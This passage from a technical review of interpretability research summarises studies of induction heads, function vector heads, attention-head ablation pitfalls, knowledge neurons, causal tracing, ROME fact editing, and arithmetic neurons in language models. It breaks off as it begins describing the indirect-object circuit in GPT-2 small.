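| InternLM2, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same category. In Llama, blocking this pattern in 3% of heads lowered accuracy on repetition to 58.7%, nearly as low as removing the heads. In InternLM2, blocking lowered accuracy to 61.2%, which was worse than removal. They conclude that the heads contribute specifically through the induction pattern. The letter tasks are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because every label follows a colon. At the final colon, the block hides all the earlier labels from the head, so any other mechanism that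 reads labels through these heads would fail too.

On ordinary language tasks, the benefit of examples was measured as the gain in accuracy from ten examples over none. For judging whether a sentence is subjective, removing 1% of induction heads from Llama reduced this benefit by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. After the induction heads were removed, Llama classified the sentiment of film reviews less accurately with ten examples than with none. For hate speech detection, there was no clear difference between removing induction heads and removing random heads. On the other tasks where examples had helped Llama, removing induction heads harmed ten-shot accuracy more than zero-shot accuracy, so it did not simply make the model worse at everything.

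Crosbie and Shutova note that this kind of experiment cannot show whether induction heads are the only mechanism involved. They also identified the heads by prefix matching alone, which does not measure what else those heads do.

### Function vector heads

In 2023 and 2024, two groups independently found that a model's internal activity on a few-shot prompt contains a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's internal activity on a new input can make it perform the task without examples. For instance, an antonym vector can make a model answer "slow" after "fast" with no example pairs in the prompt. The attention heads that carry these vectors, rather than induction heads, may explain few-shot learning.

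Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, with sizes from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head $a$ as a function vector head in three steps:

1. Average the head's output over many correct prompts for a task $t$, such as antonyms. Call the average $\bar a_t$.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, for example "hot: short, tall: cold, fast:", so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task. Call such a prompt $\tilde p$.
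3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, replace the head's output with $\bar a_t$, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ increases.

$$S_{\text{FV}}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a_t) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

If the replacement raises the probability of "slow" from 5% to 9%, the head scores 0.04 on that prompt. The researchers averaged the score over tasks and prompts, and used different tasks for the ablations.

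Few heads were in the top 2% for both induction and function vector scores. Seven of the twelve models had no overlap, and the other five had 5–15%. The two scores are still related, because the top heads on either score typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores therefore also removes some that carry function vectors.

To deal with this, when Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads, they skipped any that were among the top 2% of function vector heads, and vice versa. They removed between 1% and 20% of all heads and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each.

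Removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found. But in models above one billion parameters, removing only the induction heads that were not also function vector heads had about the same effect as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The two types had similar effects in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened in larger models.

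The comparison favours function vector heads in one respect, because their score is itself a causal effect on few-shot answers, whereas the induction score measures attention on random tokens. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing avoids selecting heads that only happen to help on the test tasks, but function vector heads are still chosen for an effect very close to the one the ablation measures. Removing the remaining induction heads caused little harm, and this result is more informative than the comparison.

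### Why the results seemed to conflict

The choice of measure explains most of the disagreement. In all but the smallest models, induction heads matter more than function vector heads for the token-loss difference, though the gap shrank as models grew. Olsson and colleagues used this measure, so their ablations support a claim about how later text becomes easier to predict. They did not test few-shot accuracy by ablation. The training experiment of Şahin and colleagues supports the same explanation, since most of the sudden rise in the token-loss difference reflected copying.

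Crosbie and Shutova did measure few-shot accuracy, so their results need another explanation. They did not exclude function vector heads, and heads that are both induction heads and function vector heads may account for part of the drop in accuracy. Their tasks also differ from many of those that Yin and Steinhardt used. Each has only a few possible labels, and the examples nearly always contain the right one, so a head that finds and copies a label can contribute directly. Results from Şahin and colleagues show how much copying can matter. On three sentence-level tasks, their ordinary model scored 39.2% when the correct answer could appear among the examples and only 4.7% when it could not. The model they trained without an incentive to copy scored 9.4% when the answer could appear.

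Both sets of results are therefore compatible with induction heads retrieving tokens and labels from the prompt while function vector heads represent the task. Nobody has yet tested this directly by repeating Crosbie and Shutova's tasks on their models with the exclusion.

### Function vector heads that begin as induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads of the Pythia models across eight training snapshots. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. In the many heads that changed from induction heads to function vector heads, the induction score fell as the function vector score rose. Heads that finished as strong induction heads never had high function vector scores.

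Yin and Steinhardt prefer the explanation that induction is a stepping stone, which models partly abandon for a more effective mechanism. Alternatively, the heads may still perform induction but have gained other functions that make their attention on random tokens less distinctive. They argue against this because removing function vector heads without significant induction scores still reduces few-shot accuracy. That result shows that such heads matter, but it does not show that heads that once performed induction have stopped doing so. The stepping-stone explanation also cannot account for function vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training, or for those in Şahin and colleagues' altered model.

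### Models that reuse their layers

How much a model depends on induction heads also varies with the way its layers develop. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three models in the 3-billion-parameter class, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary transformer with 36 layers. The second grew from four layers to 36 during training by duplicating blocks of layers, and the copies then trained separately. The third, a looped model, had 28 different layers and ran eight of them twice on every token.

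In the grown model, the twelve heads with the highest prefix-matching scores descended from four heads of the original four-layer model. Ten of the twelve came from two heads that were already strong before the first duplication. Growth had copied early induction heads into layers throughout the model.

Kapl and colleagues then repeated the ablations of Yin and Steinhardt, including the exclusion. In all three models, removing function vector heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while the token-loss difference suffered more from removing induction heads. When they removed a large enough share of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more on both measures than the ordinary one. This supports the view that the grown and looped models rely more on induction heads.

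Their results at individual positions help explain why the two measures disagree. After the first few tokens, removing function vector heads raised the loss by a roughly constant amount, while the damage from removing induction heads grew along the text. A constant increase cancels out when one loss is subtracted from another. For example, removing function vector heads might add 0.30 to the loss at both the 50th and the 500th token, while removing induction heads might add 0.05 at the 50th and 0.20 at the 500th. The token-loss difference is unchanged in the first case and falls by 0.15 in the second, even though the loss at the 500th token rose more in the first. In the ordinary model, function vector heads mattered more than induction heads for both early and late tokens, yet induction heads mattered more for the token-loss difference. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually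 became more important for late tokens too.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

The looser matching that Olsson and colleagues proposed also depends partly on separate heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. It covers Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

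To find concept heads, the researchers used multi-token words such as "waxwing", which Llama splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt was a sequence ending in "waxwing", followed by the same sequence up to and including "w". They took a head's output from just before the second "w" and inserted it into a run in which the first half of the prompt was different. If this raised the probability of "ax", the token after next, the head was probably carrying the whole word. For token heads, they used random tokens and measured the probability of the next one. The two scores were uncorrelated, and few heads ranked near the top on both. Token heads tended to attend to the next token to copy, and concept heads to the last token of the next word.

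Feucht and colleagues then replaced the outputs of each group of heads with their averages and asked the models to reproduce or transform lists of ten words. In Llama-2-7B, removing the concept heads lowered accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms, but not on copying. Without the token heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense sequences but could still do the other tasks. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, which have larger vocabularies, behaved similarly, but removing token heads from Pythia had less clear effects. The groups were also less distinct when all words were single tokens.

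Removing 32 token heads made models paraphrase text instead of copying it exactly. Asked to repeat a sentence beginning "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", Llama-2-7B omitted the mention of pleasure and changed "to" to "on". Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a one-line expression. These are selected examples, and removing more heads stopped the copying altogether, but the paraphrases fit the idea that a second route preserves meaning.

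Concept heads also differ from function vector heads, although in each Llama model the same head scored highest for both types. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of concept heads from a prompt that translates the Spanish for "child" into Italian, and inserted them into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese for "child". Moving the outputs of function vector heads between translation prompts instead changed the output language and kept the word's meaning.

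These results make the 2022 hypothesis more plausible in that large models do contain heads that copy in a looser sense, as it predicted. They also make it less plausible in one respect, because the heads that matter most for translation in the four models here are mostly different from those that copy random tokens. The standard prefix-matching test would therefore miss many of them, so an ablation that selects heads by this test provides little evidence on whether induction in the broader sense drives in-context learning.

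### Recalling a list in order

The literal kind of induction has its clearest effects on tasks that require exact order. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model a list of 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of one word from the middle, and averaged the next-word probabilities over 5,000 orderings to cancel out the effects of the words' meanings. Five of the eight models favoured the word that had followed the repeated word in the list. The base version of Mistral favoured repeating the same word, and the Llama models had only a slight preference or none.

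Removing 100 heads with high induction scores greatly reduced the preference for the next word in the models that showed one. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the next word's probability was about 4.3% with a single head removed and 1.4% with 100 removed. Removing 100 random heads from outside the top 300 by induction score raised it to 6.9%. Random removals also raised the probability in most other models, perhaps because some heads normally oppose this kind of recall. But in the base version of Gemma, it fell from 7.1% to 0.5% after random removals and to 0.2% after removing induction heads, so most of the effect there was not specific to induction.

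In a few-shot version, the models saw lists of 14 letters and had to repeat a new list. With no heads removed, the instruction-tuned Llama gave the correct next letter 98% of the time. Accuracy fell to 28% when 50 induction heads were removed and to 90% when 50 random heads were removed. With 100 heads removed, it was 12% for induction heads and 21% for random heads. The choice of heads makes little difference once an ablation is large enough to disable the model.

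### What the choice of replacement changes

Bajaj and colleagues also tried mean ablation as an alternative to zeroing and found a similar but weaker effect. In their version, the head stays active but spreads its attention evenly over the text. Crosbie and Shutova use the same term for replacing a head's output with its average over unrelated passages, and Yin and Steinhardt use it for replacing the output with its average over few-shot prompts. This last average can retain information common to all such prompts, so the three procedures remove different things.

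Yin and Steinhardt repeated their comparison, replacing the ablated heads' outputs with either zeros or the outputs of other, randomly chosen heads, and the main result held in both cases. Unfamiliar inputs are a greater concern for the zero ablations of Olsson and colleagues, but they are unlikely to explain the main finding, because zeroing other heads in the same models usually moved the token-loss difference in the opposite direction.

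### When other components compensate

Ablation can also understate a head's contribution because of self-repair, in which the rest of the model makes up for the loss. Olsson and colleagues note that one cause is the normalisation before the logits. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the residual stream in the direction of the right token, and everything else adds 2 in a perpendicular direction. Dividing by the vector's length leaves a component of $6/\sqrt{6^2+2^2} \approx 0.95$ towards the right token. Without one of the heads, the component is $3/\sqrt{3^2+2^2} \approx 0.83$. Removing half of the original contribution therefore reduces the component by only 12%.

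Later layers can also compensate for removed heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* found that when the heads that copy the correct name were removed from GPT-2 small, other heads took over much of the copying. Removing heads can also have little effect because the intact model already has another route to the same answer. Feucht and colleagues found that models could still copy lists of English words without either token heads or concept heads, since either group is enough. A researcher who tested only English words would conclude that neither group matters.

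Self-repair matters most when an ablation shows little or no effect. When Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20% of heads, they left few strong induction heads to replace the missing ones, but function vector heads or concept heads could still have compensated. Their result therefore shows that large models can do these tasks without most of their induction heads, which is weaker than showing that the heads contribute nothing when present. Removing a single head is even less conclusive. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head from each of eight small models and found weak or non-significant effects on copying in the GPT-2 family, but clear effects in three other models. Removing the feed-forward layer at the same depth had an equal or larger effect.

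### Errors in the ablation itself

Some ablation code fails to remove the intended head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error in existing code and measured its effects in GPT-2 small. Each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers, and the output matrix converts all of them together into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. The correct method sets a head's 64 numbers to zero before this step. The faulty code set 64 of the 768 numbers to zero afterwards, which removes part of every head's contribution and leaves the rest in place.

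Huang tested both methods on a copying task, in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. The two methods' estimates of the 144 heads' effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Any published ranking based on the faulty method would be nearly useless. The studies above did not necessarily make this mistake. Olsson and colleagues describe removing each head's own contribution to the stream, and Bajaj and colleagues changed attention scores, which the model computes before the output matrix.

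Even a correct ablation can mislead if accuracy doesn't reflect its effect. GPT-2 small solved 99.5% of Huang's copying problems, although it gave the right word a typical probability of only about 44%. That probability could fall considerably without changing the model's top answer. The model scored 0% on simple additions, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. Huang therefore used the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, which still varied in both cases.

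The same limits affect some of the earlier results. On word pairs with ten examples, the full Llama model scored 99.4%, and removing 1% of its induction heads lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points. With five examples, the full model scored 83.1%, and the same ablation lowered accuracy by 11 points. The small loss with ten examples is therefore poor evidence that the heads matter less there. At the other extreme, Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model solved only about a tenth of the few-shot problems, so the two head types may have had similar effects in that model partly because its accuracy could not fall much further.

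Huang also picked the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying problems and compared them with control heads on the other half. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which reduces the probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. But the five heads also affected the additions, and their extra effect on copying was not clearly larger than that of random heads ($p = 0.078$). This extra effect was smaller in a repeat with 500 problems ($p = 0.274$).

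Four of these five heads are in the first two layers and the fifth is in the last. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum reports that GPT-2's likely induction heads are mostly in the middle layers or later. Zeroing heads one at a time on a task designed for induction therefore mainly identified heads that come too early to be induction heads. Early heads supply information to all later layers, so removing one can disrupt copying even if that head does not copy. When a model has several induction heads, the others can still copy after one is removed.

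## Editing and tracing facts in feed-forward layers

If feed-forward layers are memories, researchers should be able to find the weights that hold a particular fact and change them without disturbing much else. Two groups tried this in 2021 and 2022 and reported success. Later experiments confirm that such edits can work but weaken the inference that the edited weights held the original fact.

### Knowledge neurons

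Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT. They used 27,738 facts and phrased each one in several ways with the answer left blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". For each prompt, they gave every feed-forward neuron a score:

$$\text{score} = \bar w\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha = P(\bar w) - P(0)$$

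$P(w)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activity is $w$, and $\bar w$ is its normal activity. The second equality follows from basic calculus and means that the score is how much the probability of the correct answer would fall if that neuron alone were set to zero. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

The researchers kept neurons that scored at least a fifth of the prompt's highest score for most phrasings of the fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864 in the model. Pairs of facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons, while pairs about different relations shared 0.09. The number of neurons per fact is small partly because the researchers adjusted the threshold for each relation until the average was between two and five, so it does not show that four neurons are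 enough to hold a fact.

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, for example from 0.50 to about 0.36. Doubling their activity raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for being active had almost no effect. The drop is close to guaranteed, since the score used to choose the knowledge neurons already measures what happens when a neuron is set to zero.

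Text from the web provides more independent evidence. The neurons' average activity was 0.485 in sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer masked. It was 0.019 in sentences retrieved for the subject alone, with a random word masked. But the model had to produce the answer only in the first set of sentences, and most of the neurons were in the top layers, at the position of the masked word. They may help express an answer that earlier layers have already retrieved.

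Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the neurons' output vectors and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching that they call causal tracing. They applied it to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works as follows:

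1. Run the model normally and save its activations. It predicts "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model loses information about the subject and will probably answer wrongly.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation at one position and layer. Everything after that point runs as usual.
4. Measure how much the probability of "Seattle" rises compared with the noisy run.

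On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. Restoring only feed-forward outputs at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

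In a further test, they restored the residual stream at the subject but held the feed-forward outputs there at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values instead had no comparable effect. Information about the subject therefore seems to need processing by the middle feed-forward layers before the model can use it to answer.

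This is good evidence about activations but less direct evidence about weights, because a layer can pass on information it did not store.

### Writing a new fact into a matrix

Meng and colleagues proposed that a middle feed-forward layer receives a vector for the subject and outputs what the model has memorised about it. They tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the second matrix $W$ of one feed-forward layer. ROME treats $W$ as a linear associative memory, in which the key is the activity of all the layer's neurons together and the value is the layer's output. So a fact can involve every neuron in the layer, unlike in Dai and colleagues' account.

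To insert a false fact, ROME first computes a key $k_*$, the average neuron activity at the last token of the subject after 50 short random texts. It then uses gradient descent to find an output $v_*$ that makes the model predict the new answer, while keeping its predictions for "[subject] is a" as close as possible to the original. Finally, it changes the matrix:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

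The matrix $C$ summarises how active the neurons are, and which are active together, in a sample of Wikipedia text. The change has rank one because it is the outer product of two vectors. Multiplying out confirms that $\hat W k_* = v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$(\hat W - W)\,k = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the first is typically twice as active as the second, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If $k_* = (1,1)$, then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$ and the denominator is 1.25. An input with the key $(1,0)$ receives $0.25/1.25 = 20\%$ of the change, and one with the key $(0,1)$ receives 80%. The formula puts most of the edit on the neuron that is less active on ordinary text, which limits the damage to other memories.

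Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 such edits in GPT-2 XL. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. It also gives the percentage of prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, for which the correct answer was still more probable than the new one.

| Method | New answer, original wording | New answer, paraphrases | Correct answer, similar subjects |
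|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Editing knowledge neurons achieved little in this test. ROME changed the target fact, and the change carried over to other sentences. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, the model described Curie as working with "a fellow physician" and inventing the first vaccine. It gave astronomy as the physicist Robert Millikan's field, as it had before the edit.

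Edits generalised best at the subject's last token in layer 18, close to where tracing had found the largest effect. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence of where and how the model stores facts. But ROME chooses $v_*$ to produce the new answer, so an edit could succeed by overriding a fact stored elsewhere. ROME's algebra also works for any matrix, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to several matrices in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

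### Tracing does not predict where to edit

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing one fact at a time, for 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. Its main measure was the increase in the new answer's probability after an edit, divided by the largest increase possible. An edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 scores $0.7/0.8 = 0.875$.

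A fact's tracing effect at a layer was a poor predictor of how easy the fact was to edit there, although a larger effect should mean easier editing if editing works best where a fact is stored. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. Edits at layer 6 also worked for many facts that tracing located in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

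The average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results in the last layer. However, the conclusion also held when Hase and colleagues measured success on paraphrases and on similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL. The high scores are also a problem for the original inference, because if an edit succeeds at almost any layer, its success at one layer cannot show that the fact was there.

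Hase and colleagues also tried to make editing more like tracing. They tested erasing facts, strengthening them, and training the model to give the right answer even when the subject was noisy. The last version, which resembles tracing most closely, showed the strongest relationship between tracing results and editing success, but tracing still explained only about 3% of additional variance in that success.

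The ROME paper partly answers this objection. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that the model could store any fact equally well in any of the middle feed-forward layers. That would explain why the exact layer matters so little, but not why edits also succeeded at layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J.

Hase and colleagues defend tracing as a way to find which activations carry information about a fact while the model is running, which they see as a separate question from editing. Tracing correctly identified the last token of the subject as important, and ROME works better on average when it uses that token than when it uses another. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some of them happen to. On this view, the tracing results remain valid, but editing can no longer be used to verify them.

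### Knowledge or patterns of words?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, objected to the word "knowledge". They applied the method of Dai and colleagues to grammar, using sentences in which BERT had to choose between singular words ("this" or "that") and plural ones ("these" or "those"). The method found one neuron for the singular words and another for the plural ones. It selected the plural neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and for none of the singular combinations.

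Setting the plural neuron to zero made "both", "several" and other plural words less likely. It had the same effect on "scattered", which is not a plural word (one can write "scattered rioting") but usually appears with plural nouns. The neuron seems to reflect which words occur together as well as grammar. Zeroing these neurons rarely changed the model's choice between singular and plural. In the test with the largest effect, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%.

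These results show that a search designed to return two to five neurons can find them for grammar as well as for facts. Finding a few neurons for a fact is therefore not evidence of a special store for facts, although feed-forward layers may still store facts.

ROME had different weaknesses. When Niu and colleagues used it to edit GPT-2 XL to give Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". In larger tests on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, ROME changed the target statement in 96–100% of cases but did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

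Meng and colleagues had already written that their edits work in one direction, and that changing both takes two edits. They believe the model stores the two directions separately. If so, the failure on reversed statements is an objection to calling these associations knowledge, but not to the claim that feed-forward layers recall them. The failure on synonyms is harder to answer, because an edit about toothache should carry over to tooth pain if the layer's key represents the meaning of the phrase. At least in this example, the key seems to depend heavily on the exact words.

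### What happens when edits accumulate

The formula for ROME implies that repeated edits can damage one another. In the example with two neurons, if an earlier edit had used the key $(0,1)$, the new edit would shift the earlier fact's output by 80% as much as it shifts the new fact's output. The matrix $C$ does not specifically protect the earlier edit, because $C$ is computed from a sample of ordinary text collected in advance. Edits with very different keys interfere less, but each one adds a small error for many other inputs, and these errors can add up.

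The results in the table do not measure this, because ROME edits only one fact at a time. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts. They later developed MEMIT to insert many facts at once by spreading the changes over several layers.

Even single edits have side effects. In GPT-J, ROME reduced how often the model preferred the correct answer about similar subjects from 83.0% to 78.9%. Human judges also found text from GPT-2 XL models edited with ROME somewhat less fluent, but more consistent with the inserted fact, than text from models edited with a restricted form of fine-tuning. An edit also leaves a recognisable mark on the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one structure of the change to identify the edited layer.

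### Recall in several steps

Another reason why no single layer stands out may be that recall is spread over many layers and both kinds of component. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied about 1,200 queries in each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They used only queries that the model answered correctly, and found three steps:

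1. Early feed-forward layers add many attributes of the subject to the residual stream at its last token.
2. Attention moves information about the relation ("is owned by") to the final position.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the final position extract the matching attribute ("Apple") from the subject.

For the first step, the researchers projected the stream at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. Excluding common words, they counted how many of these appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share approached 50% in the upper layers. Setting ten consecutive early feed-forward layers to zero at this position reduced it by about 88%, whereas doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. Zeroing ten layers is a drastic intervention, but the difference is informative because both tests zeroed the same number of layers.

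To test the other steps, Geva and colleagues prevented the final position from attending to particular words. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The relation therefore seems to reach the final position before the model retrieves the answer.

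They then checked which components promoted the answer at the final position. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer had the answer as the top token in its output for 68.2% of queries, and at least one feed-forward layer did for 31.3%. Just before attention extracted the answer, it ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector. The attention heads were therefore selecting one attribute from many rather than just copying the most prominent token.

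Some of the information needed for this selection is in the attention weights. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the answer was among the ten strongest outputs of a head's OV circuit for one of the subject's tokens. Nichani and colleagues had proved that attention matrices can store facts in an artificial task, and the OV results suggest that trained language models do so to some extent. The evidence is approximate because the calculation uses token embeddings instead of the richer vectors that the heads receive.

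The three-step account agrees with Meng and colleagues that feed-forward layers are important at the end of the subject, but it assigns this role to a broader range of early layers. It also treats retrieving a subject's attributes as a separate step that comes before answering the question. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, similarly describe recall as several independent mechanisms that each contribute to the correct answer. If one prompt can draw on several mechanisms, the question of which single component stores the fact may have no good answer.

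### The athletes whose sports nobody could decode

Even if early feed-forward layers look up facts, their individual neurons may not be interpretable. In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to work out how Pythia 2.8B performs this lookup. They used prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes across three sports (baseball, basketball and American football). Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the sport, so the model has to combine them.

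In the team's account, early attention heads combine the parts of the athlete's name at its last token, and the next few feed-forward layers produce a vector that contains the sport. A linear projection can extract the sport from this vector. The team reduced the lookup to a network of five of the model's feed-forward layers. Given the combined name tokens, this network found the right sport for 86% of athletes in a filtered set.

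The researchers still could not break the network down into understandable steps. No single layer or small group of neurons did the lookup. Disrupting the connections between layers damaged the result, so the layers were not simply repeating the same work. The researchers concluded that they had mostly failed in their main aim, and recommended treating these layers as one large lookup table whose outputs are worth studying even if its internal workings are not.

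This may be because there is little to understand. An athlete's name usually gives no clue to the sport, so the model has to memorise each case rather than apply a general rule. The construction by Nichani and colleagues showed that this does not require a separate neuron for each fact. The team that failed to find readable steps tested only one narrow kind of fact, and such steps may still exist. But the failure is evidence against the idea that each fact has its own key-value pair.

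Researchers still use the key-value description, for example in the survey by Zhang and colleagues. It is a useful summary of a whole layer, as long as readers do not expect to find a particular fact in a particular neuron.

### Arithmetic neurons across symbols, words and code

Arithmetic is a better place to look for readable neurons because sums follow rules. In 2025, Nikankin and colleagues described how language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Some neurons respond when a number falls within a certain range, others when the result has a certain remainder or pattern of digits. Their combined effect produces the answer. Those findings came from problems written in symbols, such as "12 + 7".

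Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the same neurons also handle word problems and Python code. They studied three Llama 3 models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For each format, they replaced the activity of individual neurons at the final token with activity from a different problem and measured the effect on the answer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they searched only from layer 16 onwards, because the answer first becomes readable from the residual stream around there.

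The most important neurons for the three formats overlapped considerably. The overlap was greatest among the top 50–100 neurons in each layer and declined when the researchers included less important ones. Replacing the shared neurons' activity with averages quickly damaged performance, while doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the shared neurons active in the later feed-forward layers preserved most of the model's performance on addition and subtraction. That test left all attention heads and all earlier layers intact, so the shared neurons are sufficient only in combination with those components.

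Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. When the failed run was on a symbolic problem, this corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

They conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. The experiment only partly supports this. A neuron's output vector is the same in every format, so copying late activity from a run where the answer has already been computed could supply the answer directly. The result shows that the shared neurons can deliver the right number in either format, but the original error may have arisen earlier, for example when attention heads gathered the numbers.

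It is less clear whether the neurons keep the same role across formats. For each format, the researchers assigned each neuron one or more types of heuristic. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same types in all three formats, and the share ranged from 53.9% for addition to 20.1% for multiplication. A less strict measure divides the number of types common to all three formats by the number that appear in any of them. A neuron labelled "range" and "remainder" for symbols but only "range" for words and code would score 0.5. The average score was 0.64, well above chance.

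The same neurons therefore take part in arithmetic across formats, in overlapping but not identical roles. All three models are small by current standards, and the problems had whole-number answers below 1,000, which these models write as a single token. Longer answers would require coordinating neurons over several predictions.

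## Tracing whole circuits: attention heads and feed-forward layers together

Circuit studies start from a behaviour and try to find everything the model uses to produce it, whereas most of the studies so far examine what a given component does. The best-known circuit study examines how GPT-2 small handles a single kind of sentence.

### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how it does this, using sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3% of cases. That comparison covers only the two names. Across all possible next words, the right name's average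 probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on this task, perhaps because it scored answers differently.

One way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that occurs twice and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do roughly this. They worked backwards from the logits using path patching, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later applied to induction heads:

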